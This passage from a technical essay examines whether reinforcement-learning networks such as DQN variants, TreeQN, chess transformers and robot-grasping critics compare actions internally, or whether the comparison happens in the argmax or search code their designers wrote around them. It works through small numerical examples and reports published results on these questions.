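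The objection is right that V* depends on the alternatives, but the definition determines only which number is correct, not how a network arrives at it. The winning time in a race is by definition the smallest of the runners' times, but someone can look it up in a newspaper without seeing the other times.

Two small networks for a five-cell corridor show the difference. The corridor has an exit at each end, and leaving through either one earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of V* from left to right are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

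The first network has one input for each cell and five learned weights, which are these five values. It outputs the weight for the agent's current cell. Training could have set each weight to the average return that a good policy earned from that cell, and nothing in the network represents left or right.

The second network has a score for going left and a score for going right. In the second cell these are 0.9 and 0.729. A rectified unit computes the difference, 0.171, and the network adds it to 0.729 to get 0.9. The same operation gives the correct answer in the other four cells.

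The two networks have identical outputs in every state, although one looks up a learned pattern and the other takes an internal maximum. A correct state value is therefore equally probable whichever method a network uses, so it is not evidence for either. Anyone who already had good reason to expect an internal maximum can still expect one.

Tests on new corridors might distinguish the two. If someone blocked the left exit, a network whose left score responded to the blockage could still be right, while the five stored weights would be wrong. But that evidence would come from how the network generalizes, and a network with more stored patterns might pass the same test.

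Even the second network does not output a choice. A maximum gives the highest score but not the action that received it. The network outputs 0.9 in both the second and the fourth cell, although the shortest way out is left in one and right in the other. If this output serves only as a baseline in training, the comparison has no effect on how the finished agent acts, and the fifth part of the definition of comparison is missing. The comparison would affect the agent's actions if the policy used the same internal signals, for example through a shared trunk, but the state value does not show whether the policy uses them.

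The difficulty of computing V* in hard environments also doesn't show that real critics contain a maximum, because a critic that can't compute V* exactly has to approximate it. A standard critic has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Shan and colleagues argue that this makes some value functions too complex for it to represent. Consistent with this, they found that standard critics with 14 billion parameters had about the same error as critics with 0.6 billion. Such critics may still reduce their error by using a rough pattern, such as "solutions that keep changing direction usually fail".

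An ordinary critic estimates the value of an imperfect policy, and even the definition of that value uses an average over actions where V* uses a maximum. If such a network scored every action internally and then averaged the scores, it would have a separate signal for each option. But the effect of raising one score on the average would not depend on the other scores, so the averaging would not depend on which option was better.

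### State value in hidden layers

The same limit applies to a state value found inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from activations. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for state value in agents trained with PPO to play Pong. They called this a natural first step toward finding search, and thought the policy network probably needed some internal representation of value to pick an action.

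The project's first kind of probe used no labels. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so the project trained the probe to give opposite numbers for the two players' views of the same moment. This had some success in finding value in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, the probe mostly detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. A second kind of probe, trained to match the value head's outputs, did find value in the policy network. But the project did not measure how accurate the probes were, and the second probe may have mainly reconstructed value from the ball's position.

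In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that probes could predict from less than 1% of the neurons in a layer whether a language model would answer a problem correctly. They then set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on 500 maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, compared with 74.6% when they removed the same number of random neurons. Removing value neurons in one of the layers hardly changed the model's performance on factual questions.

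Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Even if the model does use a state value when it reasons, it might only check its work more carefully when its chance of success drops, without estimating what any alternative step is worth. A fuel gauge can similarly lead a driver to stop without helping the driver choose between two roads.

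Xu and colleagues motivate their search with an idealized relation between policy and value:

log π*(a|s) = (Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) / τ

Here τ is a positive constant that sets how random the policy is, and V* is a "soft" maximum that also takes the lower action values into account. The relation makes it plausible that a capable policy contains information about value. But if every action value in a state rises by 5, V* also rises by 5 and the policy stays the same, so value can change without affecting choice. Trained networks can also separate the two, as in a chess network whose value head and policy head disagree. To be relevant to comparison, a probe would have to find a separate number for each action, which a Q-network already outputs.

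## Why a list of action values is not yet a comparison

A Q-network gives more information than a value head because it evaluates several options. Its outputs have the first three of the five parts of a comparison: separate signals, scores and a common scale. The argmax that the designers supplied provides the other two, an operation that relates the scores to each other and an effect on what the agent does.

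The designers also supplied the actions that the network evaluates. A network with one output per action needs a fixed set of actions, which a continuous quantity such as steering angle or motor torque doesn't provide. Bista notes that such methods are most natural when the set is discrete and not too large.

### Each output has its own weights

In the network of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the last hidden layer has 256 units. The output layer after it is linear and has one output per valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. If h(s) stands for the activations of the last hidden layer in state s, the output for action i is

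Q(s,aᵢ) = wᵢ·h(s) + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is a list of weights used only for action i, bᵢ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

For example, a tiny network could have two hidden units, three actions (A, B and C), and constants set to zero. In some state, h = (1, 2).

| Action | Weights | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7 |
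| C | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 |

Argmax picks B. If we change B's weights to (−0.1, 0.3), B's value falls to 0.5 and argmax picks A, although A's weights, the activations and A's sum of 0.6 have not changed. A's value would still be 0.6 if we deleted B and C, or computed the three values on separate computers that never communicated.

In a softmax over the same three numbers, by contrast, lowering B from 0.7 to 0.5 raises A's share from 34.2% to 36.7%, because the softmax divides by a total that includes B.

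An observer can use the weights to work out which action scores higher. Subtracting B's original weights from A's gives (0.3, −0.2), so B scores higher than A whenever the second activation is more than 1.5 times the first. But no unit in this network computes that difference, so the observer has to do the subtraction.

### What the training loss rewards

Training might still teach the network to put its actions in order, if the loss rewarded that. The DQN update works on one remembered step at a time: the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s'. The training code first computes a target,

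y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s',a';θ⁻)

where θ⁻ stands for the weights of an older copy of the network. It then adjusts the current weights θ to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s,a;θ))².

Suppose the agent tried A in the state above, where the estimates were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. It received no reward, and the older copy gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for the three actions in the next state. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the squared error is (0.81 − 0.6)² = 0.0441. This calculation doesn't use the first state's estimates for B and C, so the error would be the same if B's estimate were 70 instead of 0.7. The only comparison in the update is the maximum over the next state's three values, which the training code computes.

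The loss can even be lower for estimates that rank the actions wrongly. Suppose the true values of actions A and B are 0.70 and 0.69. Estimates of 0.69 and 0.70 rank them wrongly, and their squared errors sum to 0.0002. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 rank them correctly, but their squared errors sum to 0.0761, about 380 times as much. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) note this mismatch in a footnote to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, saying that the loss is about values while performance depends on the policy.

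Perfectly accurate action values would be in the right order, and a well-trained network's values are often close enough. The order is then a by-product of fitting each value separately. It also partly reflects how the designers chose to represent rewards. The original DQN replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that the same settings would work across games with very different scores. An immediate gain of 500 points therefore counted the same as a gain of 10.

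### Selection and evaluation in Double DQN

Double DQN, a widely used variant, separates "selecting" an action from "evaluating" it in order to correct a bias, though the terms sound more like deliberation. When estimates contain errors, the highest one tends to be too high. If m actions are all worth the same and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is a third for two actions and almost 0.9 for eighteen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that DQN consistently overestimated its own returns on Atari games, and that in some games the score dropped as the overestimation set in.

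Their remedy changes only the target:

y = r + γ Q(s', argmaxₐ′ Q(s',a';θ); θ⁻)

The current network now selects the best action in the next state, and the older copy provides its value. In the example, suppose the current network gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 for the next state. The second action has the highest value, and the older copy values it at 0.7. The target for A is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 instead of 0.81. Fully fitting A's value to this target would leave it below B's, whereas the DQN target would have raised it above B's.

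Both steps are part of the training code and do not run after training. A trained Double DQN agent has the same layers as a DQN agent, followed by the same argmax, and differs only in its weights.

van Hasselt and colleagues also note that overestimating all the values by the same amount should not make the policy any worse, because the preferences between actions would stay as they were. So the quality of the values and the quality of the choices can come apart in both directions.

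### The dueling network

The dueling network is a harder case, because each of its outputs depends on the scores of all the actions. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) split the network into two streams after its convolutional layers. One stream outputs the state value, V(s), and the other outputs an advantage, A(s,a), for each action. Since an advantage is an action value minus a state value, the obvious way to recombine them is Q = V + A.

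The trouble is that training only constrains Q. If V is 5 and the advantages are −1, 1 and 0, the action values are 4, 6 and 5. If V is 105 and the advantages are −101, −99 and −100, they are 4, 6 and 5 again. No amount of data about Q can decide between the two, which is what it means to call V and A unidentifiable. Wang and colleagues report that the plain sum also performed poorly. They therefore subtract the mean of the n raw advantages:

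Q(s,a) = V(s) + (A(s,a) − (1/n) Σₐ′ A(s,a'))

With V = 5 and raw advantages of 1, 3 and 2, the mean advantage is 2 and the action values are 4, 6 and 5. If the third raw advantage rises from 2 to 5, the mean becomes 3 and the action values become 3, 5 and 7. The values of the first two actions each fall by 1 because the third action's raw advantage rose, which looks like competition between options. The last layer of an ordinary Q-network cannot produce this effect.

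But the subtraction takes the same amount from every action. The first action was 2 points below the second before the change and still is afterwards. As Wang and colleagues point out, the action values always have the same order as the raw advantages, so a program that only needs to choose an action can skip the value stream and apply argmax to the advantage stream. The mean also doesn't depend on which score is larger, since swapping the 1 and the 3 would leave it at 2. And the subtraction has no trained weights, so it links the outputs of an untrained network in the same way.

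The last layer of the advantage stream is linear, so subtracting the average of all the actions' weights from each action's weights beforehand makes the separate subtraction unnecessary. The outputs are identical in every state, and what remains is an ordinary linear layer like the one for A, B and C.

Wang and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts the largest raw advantage instead of the mean. With a state value of 5, raw advantages of 1, 3 and 2 then give action values of 3, 5 and 4. This version does compute a maximum in the forward pass, but the designers built that step in. Subtracting the maximum shifts every action value by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action has the highest value. Wang and colleagues used the mean in all their reported experiments because it made training more stable.

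Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in the mean version, the "value" stream outputs the mean of the action values. The centred advantages add up to zero, so averaging the action values leaves only V. In the example, the stream outputs 5, the mean of 4, 6 and 5. This is the correct state value for an agent that picks among the three actions at random, but the state value for an agent that takes the best action would be 6. Wang and colleagues had already conceded that their V and A were off target by a constant. The labels on an architecture diagram are therefore weak evidence of what a number means, and even weaker evidence of what the network does with it.

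*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured which pixels most affected the value and advantage streams in the driving game Enduro. The value stream was sensitive to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream, measured at the top-scoring action, was sensitive to cars directly ahead and to little else when the road was clear. This division is sensible, since steering matters only when there is something to hit. The pixel maps show that a nearby car changes the action scores. They are not evidence of deliberation, because they don't show whether anything in the network then relates those scores to each other.

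### Sharing values to learn faster

The argument for the dueling design was that it would learn faster. An update to an ordinary Q-network directly adjusts the output of one action, while every update to a dueling network also adjusts V, which all the actions share. Wang and colleagues tested this in a small maze of corridors where they could compute the true values. With 5 actions, the two designs learned about equally fast. When they added actions that did nothing, for a total of 10 or 20, the dueling network learned faster. On Atari, it beat a single-stream network of about the same size in 43 of 57 games.

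Nagarajan and colleagues did not find this advantage over a DQN with more modern training settings. Their own mean-expansion layer shares values without a second stream. The network first outputs a list of n numbers z, and a fixed final layer turns them into action values:

qᵢ = zᵢ + k × mean(z)

With z = (3, 1) and k = 2, the mean is 2, so the layer adds 4 to both numbers and gives (7, 5). The gap between them is still 2. Again, every output depends on every action's score, but the designers fixed this dependence in advance and it cannot change the order.

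If an ordinary Q-learning step on a table of values would raise one of two action values by 1 and leave the other alone, the same step with this layer and k = 2 raises the first by 5 and the second by 4. The common level rises much faster, but the difference between the actions changes by 1 in both cases. On 57 Atari games, a DQN with this layer and k equal to the number of actions matched the best performance of plain DQN within 40% of the training time. Tying the outputs of a Q-network together can therefore speed up learning considerably without adding any comparison that affects which action is chosen.

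### How stable the order is

The order of the actions may be fragile if it is a by-product of separately fitted numbers, because the gaps between those numbers are often tiny. Wang and colleagues report that after training with Double DQN on the game Seaquest, the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. An error of 0.3% of that value is enough to swap the two actions.

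Schaul and colleagues measured how often such swaps happen. They compared a network before and after a single update and counted the states from the agent's memory in which argmax gave a different action. In a typical run of DQN on Atari, one update changed the top action in about 10% of states. They call this policy churn. Over the ten million updates of a full run, the top action in an average state would change about a million times. Even late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably already optimal, each update changed the top action in about 5% of states.

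The finding surprised practitioners. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

The small network from before shows how one update can affect other states. The agent tried A, and the error was 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21. With a step size of 0.1, updating only the last layer changes A's weights from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.421, 0.142). In the state where the agent tried A, A's value rises to 0.705, just above B's. The top action also changes in another state, with h = (1, 1.6), that wasn't used in the update. A was worth 0.56 there and B 0.58, but A is now worth about 0.65. In a real network the update also changes the trunk, and with it the activations in every state.

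Schaul and colleagues tried out several explanations:

- Most of the swaps were not between actions with the same effect, so redundant actions explain little.
- Fixing the data, or replacing the moving targets with actual returns, left churn about as high as before.
- Freezing most of the network, so that only a linear part could learn, made churn drop dramatically.
- Advantage Learning, an algorithm that deliberately lowers the values of the actions that are not the best, widened the gaps and reduced churn substantially.

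They conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network in which every update can affect every state and action. The result for Advantage Learning is also informative because its training target, unlike that of ordinary DQN, includes a term that relates the actions of one state to each other.

These results are consistent with training that does not directly preserve the order of the action values, but they are only weak evidence that the network doesn't compare actions. A network that had learned a firm judgment of which action is best would presumably change it in fewer than one state in ten per update. But a network that did compare its actions would also keep changing its choice if the scores it compared were nearly tied and shifted slightly with each update. Many changes are also harmless, because in some states the actions have no effect, and going up then left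 often leads to the same place as going left then up. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, so the order in each state no longer changes.

Churn also occurs in agents that don't output a list of action values. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value*, found clear policy churn in PPO, whose critic outputs only a state value. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in a small four-room maze whose critic overestimated rarely visited areas. In response to those estimates, the policy began to avoid the areas, so the agent never collected the data that would have corrected the critic. Waiting for the value estimates to settle before changing the policy fixed the problem.

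Tang and Berseth also describe how churn feeds on itself. Changed values lead to changed top actions, these affect the next targets, and the next update starts from there. To dampen the cycle, they add a penalty to the loss for changes on a second batch of states and actions:

λ × mean of (Q_new − Q_old)²

The penalty reduced churn in Double DQN and improved its scores on a set of simplified Atari games. It treats each action value separately, as the original loss does, and makes the order of the actions more stable by limiting how much their values change.

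This is compatible with Schaul and colleagues' finding that churn helps the agent explore, because they also found that exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces. In their experiments, agents that stopped taking random actions after the first 2% of training often still learned well, but performance collapsed in most games when the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour. An agent whose behaviour changed only about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

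Research on both the gaps and the instability continued in 2026. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the mean-expansion layer increased the gap between the two best actions in a large majority of games. But they measure the gap relative to the average action value, which the layer also made much smaller, so the absolute gaps may have grown less than the relative ones.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) examines separate training runs of the same algorithm, which can earn similar returns but behave visibly differently. It proves that when a softmax turns action values into a policy, the difference between two runs' policies in a state is limited by how much their values differ relative to the temperature, the number the values are divided by before the softmax is applied. If one run gives two actions values of 0.6 and 0.7 and another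 gives them 0.7 and 0.6, the two agents always disagree under argmax. At a temperature of 1, each agent picks its higher-valued action only 52.5% of the time, so they behave almost identically. How much the order of the action values affects behaviour therefore depends heavily on the temperature, which is not part of the list.

### Comparison before the last layer

The evidence so far concerns the last layer, the loss and a few fixed additions, so it does not rule out that the trunk compares options earlier and the last layer only outputs the results. Training shaped the trunk's many layers freely, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a network trained from raw pixels may learn features directly relevant to telling action values apart.

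A feature can discriminate between actions without comparing them. If a unit is active when the ball is to the left of the paddle, it can raise the value of moving left and lower the value of moving right through two separate weights. The unit separates the two actions very well, even though it has no scores to compare.

The objection has a better argument in the definition of the action value. For an agent that acts optimally afterwards,

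Q*(s,a) = expected value of [r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s',a')]

The correct value of an action depends on the best choice available in the next state. To estimate that value accurately in unfamiliar situations, a network might well learn to predict the next state, score the actions there and take the highest score. But these are later actions, not the ones on the current list. The value of action A depends on what the agent could do after A, but usually not on the current value of action B. Waiting is an exception. If hovering leaves everything unchanged and earns no reward, its value is the discount factor γ times the value of the best action available now. Training for accurate action values therefore encourages comparisons between later actions much more than comparisons between the actions on the list.

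TreeQN shows what such a network looks like when people build it on purpose. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, replaced the fully connected layers of a DQN with a small tree search that runs inside the forward pass:

1. An encoder turns the screen into a list of activations that represents the current state.
2. A transition function predicts, for each action, the representation of the next state, and another function predicts the reward.
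3. The network repeats this from each predicted state, down to a fixed depth.
4. A value function scores the predicted states.
5. A backup function passes the scores up the tree, to give one value for each action in the current state.

The backup function compares the actions below it by averaging their scores with softmax weights, and this comparison changes the list of action values. Suppose going left leads to a state whose two actions score 2 and 4, and going right leads to a state where both score 3. A plain average would give 3 for each side. The softmax puts 88% of the weight on the 4, so the left side backs up about 3.76 and the right side 3. If there are no immediate rewards, γ is 0.9 and the network relies entirely on the backed-up scores, left is worth about 3.39 and right 2.7.

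TreeQN does not learn this comparison, though. Training shapes the encoder and the transition, reward and value functions, but the softmax in the backup is fixed. The softmax also applies only to later actions. With a depth of one there is no softmax, and each action's value is its predicted reward plus the discounted value of the predicted next state. Even with a deeper tree, TreeQN does not compare the values for left and right at the top. It outputs them as a list, and the program around it applies argmax.

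The results do not suggest that these inner comparisons were the main source of improvement on Atari. In Seaquest, a comparable DQN scored 3,465, TreeQN with a depth of one scored 9,302 and TreeQN with a depth of two scored 8,241. Across the nine games, a depth of two did better than a depth of one in six, mostly by a little, and worse in three. In a box-pushing puzzle, where a bad push can be impossible to undo, depths of two and three learned faster and reached higher final scores than a depth of one.

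Farquhar and colleagues also examined the trained trees and found that the scores sometimes matched common sense, ranking better sequences of actions above worse ones. But the agent often did not go on to take the actions on the highest-scoring branches. Training could shape the tree's computation in any way that improved the final values, and the result evidently did not always work as a plan. So even a diagram that includes a tree search does not establish what the trained network computes there.

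Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary DQN could learn something like TreeQN's search. In support, they cite research in which recurrent networks, which pass activations from one step to the next, learned optimization algorithms. The suggestion is reasonable, but it must be more likely for some networks than for others. The original DQN had two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer before its output, which leaves very little room to predict a next state, score the actions there and take a maximum. A much deeper network, or a recurrent one, would have more room.

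Whatever the trunk does, the list of outputs cannot reveal it, for much the same reason that a correct state value could not distinguish the two corridor networks. Let x and y be a network's values for A and B. For any two numbers,

y = x + max(0, y − x) − max(0, x − y)

One could therefore add two rectified units that compare A with B, then compute B's output from A's value and the result of the comparison. B's output would still be exactly y. Any Q-network can be rewritten this way without changing its outputs in any state, including states absent from training. The outputs, however accurate or well ordered, are therefore not evidence that the network contains those two units.

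## Where the choice is made when the network only supplies scores

When a network outputs only scores, a separate step has to turn them into an action, whatever the network computes internally. This step is easy to isolate in chess because researchers have trained very similar networks to output different quantities and written a different selection program for each.

### Three chess players

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took ten million games from the website Lichess and labelled them with Stockfish 16, a very strong program that searches through sequences of moves. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning for each position and for every legal move in it. The researchers then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's results in a single forward pass. They built three kinds of player:

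- **Action values.** The network receives one position and one move, and outputs an estimate of the chance of winning after that move. In a position with 30 legal moves, the program runs the network 30 times and plays the move with the highest estimate.
- **State values.** The network receives only a position. The program works out the position that each legal move leads to, runs the network on all of them, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. If three moves leave the opponent with winning chances of 38%, 45% and 52%, it plays the first.
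- **Behavioural cloning.** The network receives a position and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 conceivable moves, having learned to imitate Stockfish's top choice. The program runs it once, ignores the illegal moves and plays the most probable legal one.

The input to each run of the action-value network contains only one candidate move, so the network has no rival candidate to compare it with. The network might still consider the opponent's replies to that move, but those are later options. Its output layer uses a softmax to assign probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chances, so the softmax weighs possible values of one move rather than different moves.

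The program also supplies the list of legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues checked how often the top-scoring move would be legal if the players could choose from all 1,968 moves. In ordinary test positions, it was legal only 0.5% of the time for the action-value network, compared with 99.5% for the cloning network. The action-value network was never trained on illegal moves, so the scores it gives them are arbitrary. The action-value player therefore depends on outside code both to list the legal moves and to choose among them.

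The researchers fixed two weaknesses in the selection step without changing the network's weights. The network has no record of earlier positions, so it cannot detect that a move would cause a draw by repetition. The program checks for such moves and sets their value to 50%. The network also gives nearly the same score to a win in three moves and a win in five, so a player in a winning position could keep switching between plans and never finish the game. When the top five moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

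### How much the outside comparison helps

In a test with small networks of 9 million parameters, the action-value player solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, the state-value player 77.5% and the cloning player 65.7%. The first two players compare all legal moves and the third does not, but this may not explain the gaps, because the amounts of training data were also very different. One position gives one state value and one best move, but about 30 action values, so the same million games gave the action-value network about 1.6 billion examples and the other two about 55 million each.

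Ruoss and colleagues therefore retrained all three on 40 million examples each. The table shows the results of tournaments between the players, in Elo points relative to the cloning player. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Player | Network runs per move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | One per legal move | +492 | +252 |
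| State values | One per legal move | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, action values no longer had an advantage over state values. The action-value network still ranked the full list of moves better, although each of its training examples contained only one move and the loss never compared two moves.

Both value players still beat the cloning player by about 250 points. Ruoss and colleagues mainly suspect the labels. A best move carries less information than a value, because it leaves out whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They expect that training the cloning network on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap, though they did not test this. Two other differences may also contribute: the value players run the network many times per move, and the program that applies the rules of chess gives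 the state-value player the exact position after each possible move.

Comparing moves outside the network does not help much if the network's scores are poor. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same three kinds of player on far fewer games. With 100,000 games, the state-value player reached 1078 Elo and the cloning player 1467, even though both networks had the same number of examples and only the state-value player compared all the legal moves. The action-value player, with about 30 times as many examples, reached 1521.

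### Policy alone and value alone

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each have a policy head and a value head, which allows a comparison of the two within one network. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela is an open-source project based on the same method. Both normally use the two heads to guide a tree search, which explores many sequences of moves before choosing a move. Ruoss and colleagues also had them play without the search. The policy-only player runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. The value-only player runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best result.

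| Network | Policy alone | Value alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero's value-only player would score about 78% against its policy-only player, and Leela's about 67%. The value head outputs only a number, not a move, but the player built on it is stronger in both cases because the surrounding program generates the alternatives and compares them. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes the same procedure and estimates that value play is typically about 150 Elo stronger on puzzles, "but quite a bit slower".

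Leela took an average of 4.3 milliseconds per move with its policy alone and 116.8 with its value alone, and AlphaZero took 4.5 and 127.1. Using the value alone therefore took 27 and 28 times as long, which is about what one would expect from a program that runs the network separately for each legal move. The Elo gain combines the effects of an outside comparison, an exact look one move ahead and nearly 30 times as much computation. It does not measure how well either head understands chess, and it cannot show whether the policy head's single pass includes a comparison of its own.

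The gain also varies a lot between networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a gap of only 38 points between the two ways of playing with its largest network (2347 and 2385). A good policy head can evidently capture most of what the one-move lookahead adds.

According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's training games come from a tree search, and the policy head learns to predict the share of visits the search gave to each move. If the search visited three moves 300, 80 and 20 times, the targets are 75%, 20% and 5%. The search program has already compared the moves to produce these numbers, so a network can learn to reproduce them without repeating the comparison, though it could also learn to compare moves.

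### Searchless chess in 2026

Some of the strongest results without search now come from networks that need only one pass. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy-only player with a rating of 2374. The largest action-value player of Ruoss and colleagues, with 270 million parameters, is rated 2299 on the same scale and uses about 56 times as much computation per move. Comparing moves outside the network still helps, since the value-only version of Chessformer reached 2466 with about 20 times as much computation as the policy-only version.

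Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took a released Leela network of this type and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to as much as 94.9%, but its rating improved by at most about 17 points. They avoid the popular label "grandmaster-level" for such networks. The 270-million-parameter player had a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans but only 2299 against other programs, and nobody has tested any of these networks at slow, classical time controls.

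Search outside the network still adds a great deal of playing strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network whose rating, on the paper's own scale, rises from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The weights are the same in both cases, so the gain of nearly 1,600 points comes from the search program.

### Choosing from infinitely many actions

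A chess program can run a network on every legal move, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so its program can't score them all. Two well-known algorithms solve this problem differently, and they compare actions in different places.

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained robot arms to pick up objects. Their network takes a camera image and a proposed movement of the gripper, and outputs an estimate of how likely the grasp is to succeed. There is no policy network. To choose a movement, a program does the following:

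1. It samples 64 random movements and runs the network on each.
2. It keeps the six with the highest scores and fits a bell curve to them.
3. It samples 64 new movements from this curve and scores those too.
4. It uses the best-scoring region to settle on a movement.

Each decision involves 128 scored candidates. The sampling program generates them, compares them by the network's scores and discards the lower-ranked ones. The robots succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects they had not encountered in training, and they learned to nudge objects apart and to try again after a failed grasp. An observer could easily mistake this behavior for deliberation by the network.

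Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced, trains a second network, the actor, to output an action directly. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains the motive: running an optimization procedure for every action would be "painfully expensive", so the actor's output stands in for the best action. As *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes, training adjusts the actor to minimize

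−Q(s, π(s))

averaged over states, where π(s) is the actor's action. The algorithm calculates how the critic's score would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the score.

Suppose the action is one number, such as how far to turn a wheel, and the critic's score in some state is Q = 1 − (a − 0.6)². The best action is 0.6, but the actor outputs 0.2, which scores 0.84. The slope of Q there is −2 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.8, so a slightly larger action would score higher. If the update moves the output by a tenth of the slope, the actor now outputs 0.28, which scores about 0.90. After many such updates, its output is close to 0.6.

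The training code in effect compares the current action with its immediate neighbours when it computes the slope. Once training ends, the critic can be deleted. The actor turns a state into an action in one pass, without a list of candidates or an argmax, and it need not represent 0.2 or any other rejected action.

The same action-value network could be used with QT-Opt's sampling program, which would compare 128 actions at every step, or to train a DDPG actor, which might compare none when it acts. So even if the network is perfectly accurate, we can't tell from it alone whether the agent compares actions.

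### Softmax as a built-in competition

A policy head for a fixed list of actions looks more like a comparison than a Q-network does, because raising one action's logit lowers the probability of every other action, as with the scores in an attention head. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of two actions, pⱼ falls at the rate pᵢ × pⱼ as the logit of action i rises. This rate is positive whatever the weights are.

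An untrained policy network with random weights might give three actions logits of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%. If the first logit rises by 1, the probabilities become 61.2%, 20.4% and 18.4%. The second and third fall by the same proportion, so their ratio is unchanged. Because this competition occurs in a network that has learned nothing, it counts as imposed under the untrained-network test.

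A network may compute its logits without comparing the options. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* shows the usual arrangement, in which each option has its own weights and constant, as in the last layer of a Q-network. Monroe and colleagues' chess network uses a more elaborate head, which computes one list of numbers for the square a piece leaves and another for the square it goes to, then multiplies matching entries and adds the results to get the logit for that move. This head relates the two squares to each other, but it does not relate one move to another until the softmax.

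However, training treats logits differently from action values. When a network learns to imitate a correct move, the usual loss pushes each logit by the difference between its target and its current probability. If the second of the three actions above is correct, the push is +0.668 on its logit, −0.367 on the first and −0.301 on the third. Each push depends on all three logits, whereas the DQN update uses only the estimate for the action the agent took. The loss therefore rewards getting the relative scores right, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the trunk of a policy network would learn to relate its options. But the trunk doesn't have to, because each logit could separately learn how often its move is right in positions with certain features, and the softmax would then convert the logits into probabilities.

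### Is the agent the network or the whole system?

The full chess-playing system consists of a network and a program that lists the legal moves, collects the scores and picks the highest. This whole system does compare its options, since it meets all five conditions for comparison. Ye and colleagues classify the state-value and action-value players as searches of depth one, and Monroe and Chalmers describe value play in the same way. On this view, it is arbitrary to consider only the network, just as it would be odd to deny that a person compares two apartments because no single part of the brain does the whole job.

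This is true of the system. A prediction of what the player will do should include the argmax, whether the comparison happens in the weights or in a line of Python. It even seems reasonable to call the action-value player a small optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

The claim would be just as true if the network had random weights, so it cannot be a discovery about what training produced. It also does not carry over when the network is used for something else. A chess website could use the action-value network to grade moves people have already played. The network would output the same numbers, but nothing in that system would choose a move. If the program took the lowest score instead of the highest, the same network would be part of a player built to lose. A network that had learned to compare moves internally would keep that ability in any program that ran it.

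The analogy with the brain is less helpful than it looks, because the chess player has a documented division between the part engineers wrote and the part they trained, and the brain has no such division.

### Why the location matters for safety

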